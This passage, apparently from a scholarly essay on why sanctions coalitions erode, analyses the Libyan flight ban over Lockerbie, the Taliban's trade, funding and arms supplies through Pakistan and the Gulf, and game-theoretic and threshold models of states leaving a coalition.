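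By the end of the year, some leaders were flying to Libya despite the ban for reasons unrelated to Lockerbie. The Mail & Guardian's *MUSEVENI FLIES TO LIBYA* (1998) reported that Kabila spent Christmas Day there for talks on the war in his country, and that Museveni, his enemy in that war, arrived the day after Kabila left. The early flights had been gestures of support for Libya, but these two presidents seem to have gone because Qaddafi was offering to mediate.

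### Hurd's explanation of the August offer

On 24 August 1998 the United States and Britain announced that they would accept a trial in the Netherlands before three Scottish judges, under normal Scottish law except that there would be no jury. Three days later the Security Council unanimously endorsed the plan in *Security Council resolution 1192 (1998) on Lockerbie case*. The sanctions would be suspended as soon as the Secretary-General reported that the two men had arrived and that Libya had satisfied the French authorities about the UTA bombing.

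This was a considerable reversal. In November 1994 a US State Department official said that Washington was "absolutely opposed to any alternative trial venue". When Libya used full-page newspaper advertisements that December to propose a Scottish court in The Hague, the department refused to negotiate. As late as the spring of 1998, Cook still argued that Scottish judges had no jurisdiction abroad. The eventual agreement solved this problem by treating Camp Zeist, a disused American base, as Scottish territory for the trial.

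Hurd explains the reversal by the erosion of the sanctions. His argument runs as follows:

1. The Council could not force governments to apply the sanctions, so it relied on their belief that the sanctions were legitimate.
2. Libya gave sympathetic governments a respectable legal reason to disobey, which lowered the political cost of doing so.
3. As disobedience spread, the Council risked looking like an instrument of the United States and Britain, which would have weakened it in other crises.
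4. The two governments cared more about the Council's authority than about their original terms, so they accepted a venue they had previously rejected.

The Council did little to governments that broke the ban, so the opening premise is hard to dispute. The claim about Libya's legal case needs more support. Libya argued that the Council had punished it before any court had heard the evidence, while the sponsors were still asking Libya itself for documents and witnesses. It also offered to deliver the suspects to the UN Secretary-General or to the court in The Hague, so that it could claim to be defying two governments rather than the world. Hurd takes African leaders' behavior as evidence that this strategy worked. They publicized their flights, which suggests that they expected to be able to defend them. The OAU decision is stronger evidence because it repeats Libya's case almost point by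 point.

But Arab governments heard the same arguments and behaved differently. The Arab League had approved partial non-compliance nine months before the OAU did, yet a year later its members were still mostly observing the ban. An Arab official quoted in a Reuters report that RB reposted said that Arabs could not violate UN resolutions collectively and that each country should decide for itself. Hurd argues that the states that defected were undemocratic and only weakly attached to the sanctions, so a small change in incentives was enough to make them defect. But much the same was true of several Arab states that kept observing the ban. Libya's legal case probably made defiance easier for every government, while money, gratitude and exposure to American pressure help explain which ones defied the ban.

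There is good evidence that people at the UN feared for the Council's authority. Canada's ambassador said that the Council needed a "followership" to lead, and that it was losing one over Libya. Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, recalled realizing that the sanctions would lose all legitimacy unless someone found a way forward. Both remarks appeared in print only after the August offer, but the Ghanaian and Egyptian warnings came five months before it. In IPS's *UN-LIBYA* (1998), published on the day of the offer, UN officials said they had confirmed in the spring that respect for the embargo was declining in the region.

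The last step in Hurd's argument, that the threat to the Council led Washington and London to change policy, is the least certain. Neither government admitted to this link. In her *Statement on venue for trial of PanAm #103 Bombing Suspects* (Albright, 1998), Albright said that years had passed without a result and that the victims' families were increasingly frustrated, and she described the plan as a way to call Libya's bluff. Black, in the post by RB, attributes the change to the loss of international support, but he is hardly a neutral witness, since he had proposed a neutral-venue trial himself and Libya had accepted his plan in January 1994.

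Albright's explanation and Hurd's are compatible, because the offer was both a concession to the critics of the sanctions and an attempt to win them back. If Libya refused a trial that it had publicly requested, African and Arab governments would find it much harder to keep supporting it. Albright called on the organizations that had endorsed the idea to press Libya to comply, and the American diplomat Peter Burleigh warned that refusal would be "a monumental breach of faith", according to USIS (1998), the US government's information service. The sponsors were also considering an oil embargo if Libya refused, according to IPS's *POLITICS-UN* (1998), although few other Council members wanted new sanctions.

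### Expected defections

Hurd includes the September flights among the violations that put pressure on the sponsors, but those flights cannot have caused an offer made on 24 August. The unauthorized flights earlier in 1998 consisted of two reported Italian planes and visits by three African governments. These alone were hardly enough to make two permanent members of the Security Council abandon a position they had held for years.

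In August the sponsors mostly faced the prospect of more defections. The OAU had more than fifty members and had publicly set a date for all of them to stop complying. If even a large minority had acted on the decision, the ban would have collapsed across much of Africa in a single month. The United States and Britain made their offer in late August, which removed the stated reason for the general refusal just before it was due to start. The timing suggests they were responding to expected defections at least as much as to actual ones.

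The June decision may have had less influence than this sequence implies. IPS reported that Libya, in a letter asking the Council for more time, said the United States and Britain had taken months to negotiate the plan. If so, they may have started before the OAU set its deadline. Earlier signs of erosion, such as the Arab League's resolution and the March debate, would then have prompted the change of policy, and the OAU's ultimatum would have affected mainly when the two governments announced it. Hurd suggests that the timing was also influenced by the Italian flights and by the approach of the tenth anniversary of the bombing in December, when the families were likely to call for more flexibility.

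### Other explanations

One rival account is "sanctions fatigue", the idea that support for any sanctions declines over time as attention fades and enforcement becomes more tiring. Much of the Libyan record fits this account. The sanctions were six years old, the embargo on Iraq was eight, and IPS reported frustration in the Council with the length of both. Hurd accepts that the coalition was becoming harder to hold together and that this was decisive. He argues that Libya's campaign caused the difficulty, because without it African states would have done more damage to their relations with the West by breaking the ban.

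Fatigue explains the general discontent reasonably well, but not why African leaders set a deadline, attached a condition and cited three articles of the Charter. Tired governments could have stopped checking flights. Hurd cannot show, however, how quickly the sanctions would have eroded if Libya had stayed silent. The fairest reading is that time weakened the coalition and Libya's campaign gave the discontented states a common demand, which the United States and Britain could then meet.

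A second view is that the sanctions succeeded, since the United States and Britain eventually obtained a trial, compensation for the families and a change in Libya's conduct. Hurd objects that Libya gained several years' delay, prestige in Africa and a written assurance that the investigation would not extend to the two suspects' superiors. The assurance was probably the most valuable of these gains to Qaddafi. Still, a Scottish court tried the men under Scottish law, which is close to what the sponsors had first demanded.

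How much credit the sanctions deserve depends on whether Libya's 1994 offer was sincere. If it was, the sponsors could have had a similar trial four years earlier, and the later years of sanctions gained them little. If Libya made the offer because it expected a refusal, the continued pressure mattered more. Libya's behavior after August 1998 is some evidence that it had been bluffing. It asked for time to study a plan very like its own, and by late November it still had not handed over the suspects.

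Libya's economic losses are a third possible explanation. Libya's eighth comprehensive report on the damage, which Dorda sent to the UN with his *Letter dated 30 November 1998* (Dorda, 1998), covers April 1992 to the end of 1997. Libya had a strong incentive to exaggerate its losses. The United Arab Emirates said in the March debate that a UN mission had verified them, but the mission's instructions were to "hear and record" what Libyan officials told it and to consult UN staff in the country (United Nations, 1998).

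Even if the figures were inflated, the sanctions hurt Libya enough that it wanted them lifted. An American spokesman said in July 1998 that, as far as he could tell, Libya's only diplomatic activity was trying to get them lifted. The losses can explain why Libya accepted a trial, but not why the United States and Britain changed their terms. If anything, growing Libyan distress should have encouraged the two governments to wait. African leaders also cited the losses as a reason to stop complying, which weakened the coalition.

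The erosion of the flight ban therefore did more to change the terms of the handover than to prevent it. It helped Libya avoid a trial in Britain or the United States but did not free it from the sanctions. In 1998 the African states openly defied only the flight ban, which brought Libya little material relief and left the restrictions on weapons, assets and oil equipment in place. The United States and Britain could also veto any formal end to the sanctions. Libya handed over the two men in April 1999, more than seven months after the offer, and the Council suspended the sanctions.

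## The Taliban's trade and funding through Pakistan and the Gulf

Pakistan, the Taliban's main backer, told the Security Council that it was complying fully with the UN sanctions, while trucks carrying fuel, consumer goods and reportedly artillery shells crossed its border into Taliban territory. It never announced that it would ignore the sanctions, as African governments did over Libya. Erosion like Pakistan's is harder to measure than a president's flight to Tripoli, partly because lawful and forbidden goods traveled on the same roads.

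The fullest account from the time is Human Rights Watch's *Crisis of Impunity* (2001). Its researchers interviewed diplomats, military experts, journalists, a Taliban official and captured fighters, most of whom asked to remain anonymous. The researchers could document Iranian and Russian deliveries to the Taliban's opponents, the United Front, in more detail than deliveries from Pakistan, and much of the case against Pakistan is therefore testimony.

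| Lifeline | Estimated size | Status under the UN measures |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on transit trade | About $75 million in 1997 | Lawful, though smuggling the goods back broke Pakistani law |
| Fuel | Unknown | Lawful, through a gap in the rules |
| Taxes on opium | Uncertain | The Council demanded an end to the drug trade but banned only sales of a heroin chemical |
| Gulf donations | Uncertain | Lawful until November 1999, then evasion if the money fell under the freeze |
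| Arms from private dealers | Unknown | Evasion from January 2001, which Pakistan tolerated |
| Pakistani volunteers | Up to 30 percent of Taliban fighters, by one estimate | Largely a gap in the rules |
| Pakistani military help | Up to 30 trucks a day in spring 2001, some with munitions | State support, in breach from January 2001 |

### Duty-free trade through Pakistan

Afghanistan has no coast, so many of its imports landed at Karachi. Under the Afghan Transit Trade Agreement, Pakistan let sealed trucks carry these goods to Afghanistan free of Pakistani duty. Traders turned this into a smuggling business:

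1. A trader landed goods in Pakistan, declared that they were going to Afghanistan and paid no duty.
2. Sealed trucks took the goods over the border, where the Taliban charged a toll.
3. The trucks turned around and brought the goods back into Pakistan illegally.
4. Shopkeepers sold them in smugglers' markets for less than an honest importer could charge.

If Pakistan charged $100 in duty on a television, a trader who smuggled it in through Afghanistan saved money as long as the Taliban's toll, the extra transport and any bribes came to less than $100. The higher Pakistan set its tariffs, the more the Taliban could charge. Pakistan could therefore have reduced the Taliban's income by cutting tariffs or policing the smugglers' markets, without any action by the UN.

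The trade was very large for such a poor country. *Afghanistan's trade relations with neighbouring countries* (Khan 2001), a survey for the UN Development Programme and the World Bank, put Afghanistan's exports and re-exports at $1,227 million in 2000. Nearly $1,100 million of this was unofficial re-exports, so about nine-tenths of what left the country came from elsewhere. Imports were $1,202 million. The survey covered the main trading centers and border routes, but smuggling is poorly recorded, so the totals are less precise than they look. A Pakistani researcher cited by Human Rights Watch estimated in 1999 that smugglers brought back 80 percent of the goods sent through under the agreement.

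The Taliban received only a small part of this trade's value. A 1999 World Bank study by Z. F. Naqvi estimated that they earned $75 million in 1997 from taxing smuggling between Afghanistan and Pakistan. Duties on trucks were their most important official source of income. Trucking cartels in the Pakistani border towns of Quetta and Chaman reportedly backed the Taliban when the movement began its first major operation in 1994, because it promised to clear the roads of warlords who preyed on traffic.

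Pakistan's treasury probably lost more from this trade than the Taliban gained. The smuggling cost it at least $800 million in customs revenue in the three years after 1992, or about $270 million a year. The government tolerated the smuggling partly because many influential people profited. Traders paid provincial officials to let the smugglers' markets operate, and officials also made money from permits to export food and fuel to Taliban territory. One journalist told Human Rights Watch that army officers at the border had grown so rich from smuggling that they needed a convoy to move their belongings to the next posting.

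None of this trade breached the UN sanctions, because the Council had not banned ordinary commerce. Pakistan tolerated offenses against its own customs law but had no duty to the UN to stop them. The asset freeze is a less clear case. It was meant to keep funds from reaching the Taliban, and Pakistani truckers' tolls did reach them, but it applied to funds that the sanctions committee had designated. *Letter dated 17 January 2002 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (Valdivieso, 2002), the committee's annual report, describes lists of people and organizations and mentions no attempt to designate road tolls.

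### Fuel, opium and money from the Gulf

Fuel reached the Taliban through only two transfer points in Pakistan and one in Turkmenistan, according to Human Rights Watch. Saudi Arabia supplied some of it through Pakistan at heavily subsidized prices. A handful of inspectors could have watched all three points, which made fuel the easiest of these supplies to control, but the Council had not banned it. A total ban would have hurt civilians, who needed fuel for transport during a drought, although a ban on aircraft fuel alone would have hurt them much less.

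The Taliban also taxed opium, which traveled the same routes as other smuggled goods, often with the same carriers. In 2000 they banned poppy growing. Iran's delegate questioned their motives in the UN Security Council's *4325th meeting* (2001), pointing out that the ban followed several years of abundant crops and did not cover storing, processing or selling opium. He estimated that the stockpiles could supply the market for about ten years. Iran had reason to discredit the Taliban, whose enemies it armed, but the point about the ban's scope was fair. A ban on new production can benefit dealers who hold large stocks, because it raises the price of the opium they already have.

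Gulf money came from governments and private donors. Saudi Arabia became the Taliban's main financial supporter in 1996, after its intelligence chief, Prince Turki al-Faisal, visited Pakistan. In June 1998 Turki reportedly met the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, and promised money to buy off enemy commanders that summer. Saudi Arabia reportedly stopped official aid after the embassy bombings in August, under American pressure. Private donations continued, many of them through charities, which could spend part of the money on the war.

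The freeze on Taliban funds began only in November 1999, so it did not apply to the official Saudi aid. It could apply to later donations, but a bank that receives money for an Islamic charity cannot easily tell whether the charity will buy flour or ammunition. In a January 2002 interview with the broadcaster RFE/RL, Michael Chandler, the head of the UN's monitoring group, estimated that total support for the Taliban and al-Qaida had reached hundreds of millions of dollars over the years (McMahon, 2002). The estimate combines both organizations over an unstated number of years, so it cannot be used to calculate the Taliban's annual funding.

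Osama bin Laden, the Taliban's guest, was also thought to pay them for protection, although the Saudi authorities had frozen much of his fortune, which Human Rights Watch put at $300 million. He also reportedly maintained a unit of 400 foreign fighters, which the Taliban used as an assault force near Kabul. The Taliban would therefore have lost money and soldiers as well as prestige by surrendering him.

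The committee itself approved an exemption that let some money through. The International Air Transport Association collected navigation charges from airlines on behalf of Afghanistan's civil aviation ministry. On 10 August 2001 the committee authorized a second installment for the ministry's expenses, on condition that it received reports on how the money was used.

### Weapons and fighters

Pakistani companies bought weapons and spare parts for the Taliban in Hong Kong and in Dubai, the main trading port of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Former officers of Pakistan's military intelligence agency, the Inter-Services Intelligence Directorate (ISI), ran or worked for several of these companies. Benazir Bhutto's government had dismissed dozens of officers in the mid-1990s, and some went into business using their Taliban contacts.

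Weapons arrived at Karachi in sealed containers, which the transit agreement exempted from inspection, and continued to Afghanistan by truck. Traders also brought ordinary consumer goods from Dubai, and a container of televisions looked the same from the outside as one of mortar parts, so the lawful trade provided cover for forbidden shipments.

The Taliban used these dealers partly to escape Pakistani control. The ISI released large quantities of fuel and ammunition only for operations it had approved, and the Taliban sometimes wanted to fight without its permission. Pakistan was their most important patron, but its influence over them was limited, and the private market reduced it further.

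The Pakistani state's help was more extensive. Human Rights Watch concluded that senior army and intelligence officers helped plan major Taliban offensives, and observers reported that Pakistani aircraft helped rotate Taliban troops in late 2000. American officials suspected Pakistani involvement when the Taliban captured the northern town of Taloqan that September. The attackers fought at night, opened the assault with long artillery fire and halted in good order after the town fell, none of which was typical of the Taliban. The United States sent Pakistan a formal diplomatic note asking for assurances that it had not been involved.

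Most of this evidence predates the arms embargo, which took effect in January 2001. Pakistani help at Taloqan would therefore not have broken UN sanctions, though it would have broken the Tashkent Declaration of July 1999, in which Afghanistan's neighbors, Russia and the United States agreed not to give military support to any Afghan party. The main evidence of a later breach comes from April and May 2001, when up to 30 trucks a day were crossing at Torkham, on the road from Peshawar to Jalalabad. Sources inside Afghanistan said that some carried tank rounds, artillery shells and rocket-propelled grenades, but did not say how many.

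Even a convoy of 30 trucks used little of that road's capacity, which a UN study put at 21,000 metric tons a day. If each truck held 20 tons, the convoy would have used less than 3 percent of it. According to the study, monitors could watch the two main roads fairly easily, but not the many mountain tracks along the 2,430-kilometer border.

Pakistani volunteers also supported the Taliban. Religious parties recruited them openly at mosques and schools and sent them across the border by bus. Captured fighters said that Pakistani guards checked other travelers' papers but not theirs. One retired senior Pakistani officer estimated that Pakistanis in these units made up as much as 30 percent of the Taliban's fighting strength. The Council had ordered states to withdraw officials who advised the Taliban on military matters, but only asked them to urge their other nationals in such roles to leave.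 A government that let volunteers cross therefore violated the spirit of the embargo more clearly than its wording.

### How much income could the sanctions reach?

The World Bank's estimate of $75 million in trade taxes allows a rough calculation of the share of the Taliban's income that sanctions could reach. In principle, sanctions could reach donations and money held abroad, but not road tolls or opium taxes inside Afghanistan. The other amounts below are assumptions, chosen to show how the share changes.

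| Assumed reachable income | Share of total if trade taxes were the only other income | Share if opium taxes added $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 12% | 9% |
| $25 million | 25% | 20% |
| $75 million | 50% | 43% |

Perfectly enforced sanctions would have reached half of the Taliban's income only if donors had sent at least $75 million a year through channels that banks could block. The trade figure is from 1997, and toll income may have changed by the time the sanctions began. But the trade was still worth more than a billion dollars in 2000, so the tolls were probably still not trivial.

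Counting only cash understates what the arms embargo could have done, because it leaves out the free ammunition, military advice and repairs that the embargo also forbade. Toll money would also have been less useful to the Taliban if nobody would sell them shells. Strict enforcement by Pakistan could therefore have hurt them much more than the frozen accounts did, although Pakistan would have had to stop the private dealers as well as the army.

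Western intelligence sources said that Saudi Arabia offered the Taliban as much as $400 million for bin Laden, more than five times their estimated annual income from trade taxes. The offer divided the Taliban leadership, but they did not hand him over. If the report was accurate, even losing all of that tax income might not have changed their decision.

### The UN's experts and the missing field team

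Resolution 1333 provided for a committee of five experts to recommend ways of monitoring the arms embargo and the closure of training camps. They started work on 19 March 2001 under Haile Menkerios of Eritrea and visited the countries around Afghanistan. Their report appeared in the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 May 2001 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2001).

The experts found that arms and ammunition were still reaching the Taliban, and rejected the claim that it was relying on old stocks. They linked the war to drug money. They also noted that nobody was monitoring flights thought to carry tank and artillery ammunition from Pakistan to the Taliban and from Iran to the United Front (Recknagel 2001, RFE/RL). Only the flights from Pakistan would have breached the UN embargo.

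Afghanistan's neighbors cooperated poorly on border control because of political disputes, especially between Pakistan and Iran, and because their security services did not coordinate. The experts could not establish how one group of Uzbek guerrillas had entered Uzbekistan; some governments told them it was through Turkmenistan and others through Tajikistan, according to McMahon (2001). Russia had tens of thousands of troops on the Tajik border but did not claim to control it.

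The experts proposed the following:

- **A monitoring office.** Specialists in arms trafficking, drugs, money laundering and terrorism would collect information and publish findings about the camps. The experts suggested Vienna, which was closer to the region than New York and already housed the UN's drug control office (UN News' *Afghanistan*).
- **Field teams.** Customs, border and counterterrorism specialists would work in each neighboring country, help its border services and check allegations of sanctions-busting.
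- **Limits on military fuel.** The Council would urgently consider adding aircraft turbine fuel, and special fluids and lubricants for armored vehicles, to the embargo.

They had no mandate to decide who was responsible for violations, as the sanctions committee's chairman, Alfonso Valdivieso of Colombia, made clear when the Council discussed the report on 5 June. The delegate of Afghanistan, who represented the Taliban's opponents, complained that UN documents used only the words "deeply concerned" about Pakistani involvement and never called it aggression. France's delegate said the Council had to take the neighbors' assurances at face value. China's ambassador doubted that monitors could do much on his country's cold, almost empty stretch of the border, according to the United Nations summary of the debate. Nearly everyone agreed that no system would work without the neighbors' cooperation.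 That dependence gave the state most suspected of helping the Taliban a large say in how the embargo was policed.

The Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1363 on 30 July 2001, in a three-minute meeting. The resolution provided for no more than five experts, based in New York, to monitor the sanctions. It also created a Sanctions Enforcement Support Team, which could post at most 15 specialists across the six neighboring states, or two or three per country if spread evenly (United Nations, *Security Council Requests Secretary-General to Establish Mechanism for Monitoring Sanctions Against Taliban*, 2001). It did not extend the embargo to fuel, and it required the team to work in full consultation with the host governments.

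The field team was not in place before the attacks of 11 September. The Council had asked the Secretary-General to set up the whole mechanism within 30 days, by 29 August. McMahon reported in early August that officials hoped to choose the five New York experts by the end of the month, and that those experts would then recruit the team. But Valdivieso records that the Secretary-General appointed them only on 18 September. Three of the five then could not serve and had to be replaced.

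The team probably never deployed in its planned form. The committee's report for 2001 mentions no deployment. When the Secretary-General assigned staff to monitor the revised sanctions in March 2002, the United Nations' *Letter dated 4 March 2002 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2002) named only the New York group. The arms embargo had therefore been in force for almost eight months before the attacks with no UN monitors on the border to enforce it.

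### Why three governments backed the Taliban

Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were the only states to recognize the Taliban as Afghanistan's government. Pakistan had the most at stake. Its generals wanted a friendly Afghanistan so they could concentrate their forces on the Indian frontier, an aim they called "strategic depth". They also wanted a trade route to Central Asia and support for their policy in Kashmir. They feared that Pashtuns, who live on both sides of the border, might demand a state of their own. The Taliban were mostly Pashtun, but they appealed to religion rather than ethnic nationalism, which made them safer partners.

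Pakistan publicly denied giving the Taliban weapons or money. Its delegate told the Council in June 2001 that Pakistan "has been, and will remain, in full compliance" with both resolutions, and rejected "some baseless allegations" in the experts' report. He also said, "There are no smart sanctions; there are only dumb sanctions," and blamed them for a wave of refugees and the collapse of peace talks. Other speakers attributed the humanitarian crisis mainly to war and drought.

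Pakistan had a better argument against the arms embargo itself, repeatedly objecting that it covered only one side of a civil war. Iran and Russia could lawfully keep arming the United Front while Pakistan had to stop supplying the Taliban, so the embargo looked less like a measure against terrorism and more like an attempt to choose the winner. The European Union's embargo, in force since 1996, covered all parties, and Human Rights Watch wanted the UN to do the same because both sides had committed serious abuses.

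Pakistan had publicly agreed to an embargo on both sides, which might have suited it. The United Front's supply routes were fewer and easier to watch than the Taliban's, so applying the same rules to both could have cut off the Front while Pakistani trucks kept supplying the Taliban. Human Rights Watch recognized this problem and asked for particularly strict enforcement against the Taliban. Pakistan's objection was a reasonable argument for changing the resolution, but it did not excuse breaching it.

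Unlike the African leaders who flew to Tripoli, Pakistan had nothing to gain from defying the sanctions openly, and it had good reason not to. Foreign loans and credits funded about two-thirds of its budget, and it wanted the United States to lift the sanctions it had imposed on Pakistan after the 1998 nuclear tests. By claiming to comply, Pakistan avoided directly challenging the Council and left its critics to prove that each shipment had taken place.

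Saudi Arabia followed Pakistan in supporting the Taliban, mainly to limit the influence of Iran, which backed the Taliban's enemies. Its interest weakened once the Taliban sheltered Osama bin Laden, a Saudi exile hostile to the monarchy. It withdrew its ambassador from Kabul in August 1998 but kept recognizing their government, and it failed to stop private donations.

The UAE's motives are harder to document. Dubai profited from re-exporting goods, and charities based in the UAE kept active offices in Kabul, although the country's embassy there was reportedly empty by 2001. Recognizing the Taliban seems to have done the UAE little harm until September of that year.

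### The reversal after September 11

The UAE broke off relations with the Taliban on 22 September 2001, and Saudi Arabia followed on 25 September. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, accepted a list of American demands within days of the September 11 attacks. The demands included stopping shipments of arms and fuel, keeping volunteers from crossing the border and letting American aircraft use Pakistani airspace. Pakistan let the Taliban keep an embassy in Islamabad until November, but it had already sided with the coalition bombing Afghanistan.

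The September 11 attacks made it riskier for these governments to ignore the UN arms embargo, although no new resolution had changed their obligations under it. Before the attacks, Washington had sent Pakistan a diplomatic note and maintained sanctions over its nuclear program. The journalist Ahmed Rashid, a leading authority on the Taliban, warned in an interview with Recknagel that July that more American pressure could provoke a severe backlash from Pakistan's army and Islamic parties. Two months later, Pakistan faced the much greater danger that the United States would treat it as an enemy in a war.

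The attacks also shocked the three governments, as they did most others, and made the Taliban less useful to Pakistan, since a movement about to lose power could not offer it strategic depth. But earlier episodes suggest that outside threats could change Pakistan's behavior quickly. In August 1998, fighters killed eight Iranian diplomats in the northern city of Mazar-i Sharif, and Iran massed a force on the border that eventually approached 250,000 men. The Taliban's advance east of the city suddenly faltered. Western military observers told Human Rights Watch that Pakistan had withdrawn its advisers to keep the crisis from escalating.

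An American threat had produced a less complete change in 1994. Washington came close to listing Pakistan as a sponsor of terrorism, which would have cut off much of its foreign finance. Pakistan ended its open military support for its previous Afghan client, Gulbuddin Hikmatyar, but then backed the Taliban and denied doing so.

Much the same happened after 2001, when Taliban leaders who had fled the American invasion found refuge in Pakistan. The International Peace Institute's *Al-Qaida Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2012) quotes the UN's monitors, who said that Taliban on the sanctions list had money, unfrozen assets and "no shortage of weapons", and reportedly traveled between Afghanistan and Pakistan. Pakistan could stop tolerating the Taliban within days when the consequences of continuing became much worse. Once American attention moved elsewhere and those consequences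 eased, Pakistan had less reason to keep the border closed to them.

The monitors had also lost some of their independence. The New York group created in 2001 was controversial because it publicly named states that did not comply, and critics said it read its mandate too broadly. The Council let the group's mandate expire in 2004 and replaced it with a team that was supposed to work more closely with the sanctions committee and governments.

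### The Taliban sanctions in 2025–2026

The UN still sanctions the Taliban, though in a different form. In 2011 the Security Council separated the Taliban sanctions list from al-Qaida's to encourage peace talks. By the time the Taliban returned to power in August 2021, the measures covered listed people and organizations instead of territory. That December the Council decided that humanitarian aid and other activities supporting basic needs in Afghanistan did not violate the asset freeze, and it has since cited that decision when renewing the sanctions.

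The current measures are an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo under resolution 2816 of 2026. On 28 April 2026 the committee amended 17 names, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Sanctions Committee Established Pursuant to Resolution 1988 (2011) Amends 17* (2026). One of them was Abdul Kabir, a deputy in the Taliban's council of ministers before 2001. The monitoring team has also continued its work since the war ended, and the committee's chair forwarded the team's sixteenth report on the Taliban in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 December 2025 from the Chair of the Security Council* (2025).

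Pakistan chaired that committee in 2025 as an elected member of the Security Council. By then it was accusing the Taliban of sheltering the Pakistani Taliban, an allied movement that attacks Pakistani soldiers and civilians. Pakistan demanded that the Afghan Taliban stop sheltering the group, but they denied doing so. In October 2025 the two countries' forces fought along the border for several days, until Qatar and Turkey mediated a ceasefire.

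## Why members leave a coalition

A government can want sanctions to succeed and still prefer that other governments bear the cost. Most theories of why coalitions erode start from this conflict of interest. They differ on when it leads a government to leave and whether an international organization can prevent that.

### The enforcement problem

Drezner compares joint sanctions to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. All members benefit politically if the target suffers, even those that keep trading with it. But each member bears the cost of its own lost trade, and one that keeps trading can charge more because its competitors have withdrawn.

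Walentek (2022), in *Reputation or interaction*, models this with two states that sell the same product to the target. If both sell, competition holds down the price. If one imposes an embargo, the other has the market to itself. In the simplest textbook version of such a model, with a straight-line demand curve and equal costs, a single seller earns 9 units of profit for every 4 that each of two competitors would earn. Suppose also that each state would value a joint embargo at 6 units, and that an embargo by one state alone achieves nothing. Each state then faces these payoffs:

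| | The other state imposes an embargo | The other state sells |
|---|---|---|
| It imposes an embargo | 6 | 0 |
| It sells | 9 | 4 |

Selling has the higher payoff in both columns, so both states sell and earn 4 each, although a joint embargo would have earned them 6 each. Walentek concludes from the model that the more strictly one state enforces an embargo on its own companies, the closer the remaining seller comes to a monopoly, and the more it gains by staying out.

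Governments usually face this choice many times, which can make cooperation worthwhile. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) treats enforcement as a repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which the threat of retaliation can deter cheating. Suppose each state in the example keeps up its embargo until the other sells, then sells in every later round. A state that cheats gains 3 units at once (9 instead of 6) but loses 2 in every later round (4 instead of 6). Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance that each round is followed by another reaches 60 percent.

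Retaliation of this kind works poorly in a sanctions coalition, because the loyal members would have to give up sanctions they want in order to punish a defector. They could sanction the defector instead, but Drezner doubts that they would. The loyal members have good reason to threaten punishment before a member leaves, but carrying out the threat afterward would mostly add to their own losses.

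Fearon also argues that governments have more reason to bargain hard over an agreement they expect to last for years, which can delay it. The Security Council avoided some of that bargaining over Libya by leaving oil out of the sanctions, which also removed the largest temptation to cheat.

The prisoners' dilemma does not describe every member. If a state valued a joint embargo at 10 units instead of 6, it would rather take part than sell, unless it expected the other state to leave. A coalition of such states could last indefinitely, or collapse because its members had lost confidence in one another.

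### How one departure leads to others

*Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (Martin 1993) argues that states other than the leader have an incentive to leave the sanctions effort to the leader. The leader wins their support with threats or side payments. *Coercive Cooperation* (Martin 1992) says multilateral sanctions often result from one state coercing others into taking part. Some members may therefore have joined because the leader pressured them, and care little about the target's conduct.

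According to Drezner's summary, Martin also argued that each state gains more from taking part in sanctions when more of the others do. A few early commitments can therefore draw in many governments, even if each one's support is "wafer-thin". By the same logic, each departure makes taking part less worthwhile for the states that remain.

Drezner's main example is the American grain embargo of 1980. That January, President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days later, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community pledged to limit their sales and not to exploit the embargo. Argentina was the most reluctant, but it went along because it believed the others all preferred to take part. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price, and Argentina's agriculture minister announced that the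 country would not participate. In April Argentina signed an agreement guaranteeing exports for five years.

Australia and then Canada began selling more grain to the Soviet Union, which imported a record 31 million metric tons in 1980. President Ronald Reagan lifted the U.S. grain embargo three months after taking office.

Argentina received $125 for grain worth $100 at the market price, but it could get that premium only while other exporters limited their sales to the Soviet Union. Governments that left the embargo later could expect a smaller premium or none. They probably worried more about permanently losing the Soviet market to Argentina. The embargo was also hurting the Soviet Union less by then, which made continued limits harder to justify to their farmers.

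The sequence fits the contagion argument well but does not prove it. Australia and Canada had their own grain farmers and might have tired of the embargo without Argentina's example. Argentina left first, because of the price. All of them had made voluntary pledges, so they broke no law by backsliding.

The statistical evidence for contagion is weaker than the example. Using 99 cases of sanctions since 1945, Martin found signs that cooperation by some countries made others more likely to cooperate. But the estimates were so imprecise that the plausible range for the expected number of cooperating countries always extended down to one. The estimates also concern how many states joined, which is only indirect evidence about why states leave.

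*Event Count Models for International Relations* (King 1989), which analyzes Martin's sanctions data, raises the more general difficulty that different processes can produce the same pattern of counts. If some coalitions are very large and most are tiny, governments may be copying one another, or a few targets may have been unpopular with everyone.

### A threshold model with ten states

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter developed a simple way to work out how far such a process will go. Each person in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. The main example is a riot, but the model also applies to people who sit through a boring lecture until enough others have walked out.

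Granovetter imagined 100 people who would each join a riot once a certain number of others had. Their thresholds were 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 join in. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop after one broken window.

The same reasoning applies to a coalition of ten states. The first leaves unprompted, the second leaves after one departure, the third after two, and so on up to the tenth, which leaves after nine. Each departure brings the total to the next state's threshold, so all ten leave. If the second state needs to see two departures instead of one, only the first leaves.

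| Coalition | Departures each state must see before it leaves | Average threshold | States that leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Second state slightly more committed | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| As above, but the target buys off the tenth state | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 0 | 3.7 | 10 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the thresholds of real governments. But two coalitions with almost the same level of commitment can end very differently, so Granovetter's warning against inferring what individuals want from what a group does applies here. If nine members stay, they may be firmly committed or ready to leave after one more departure.

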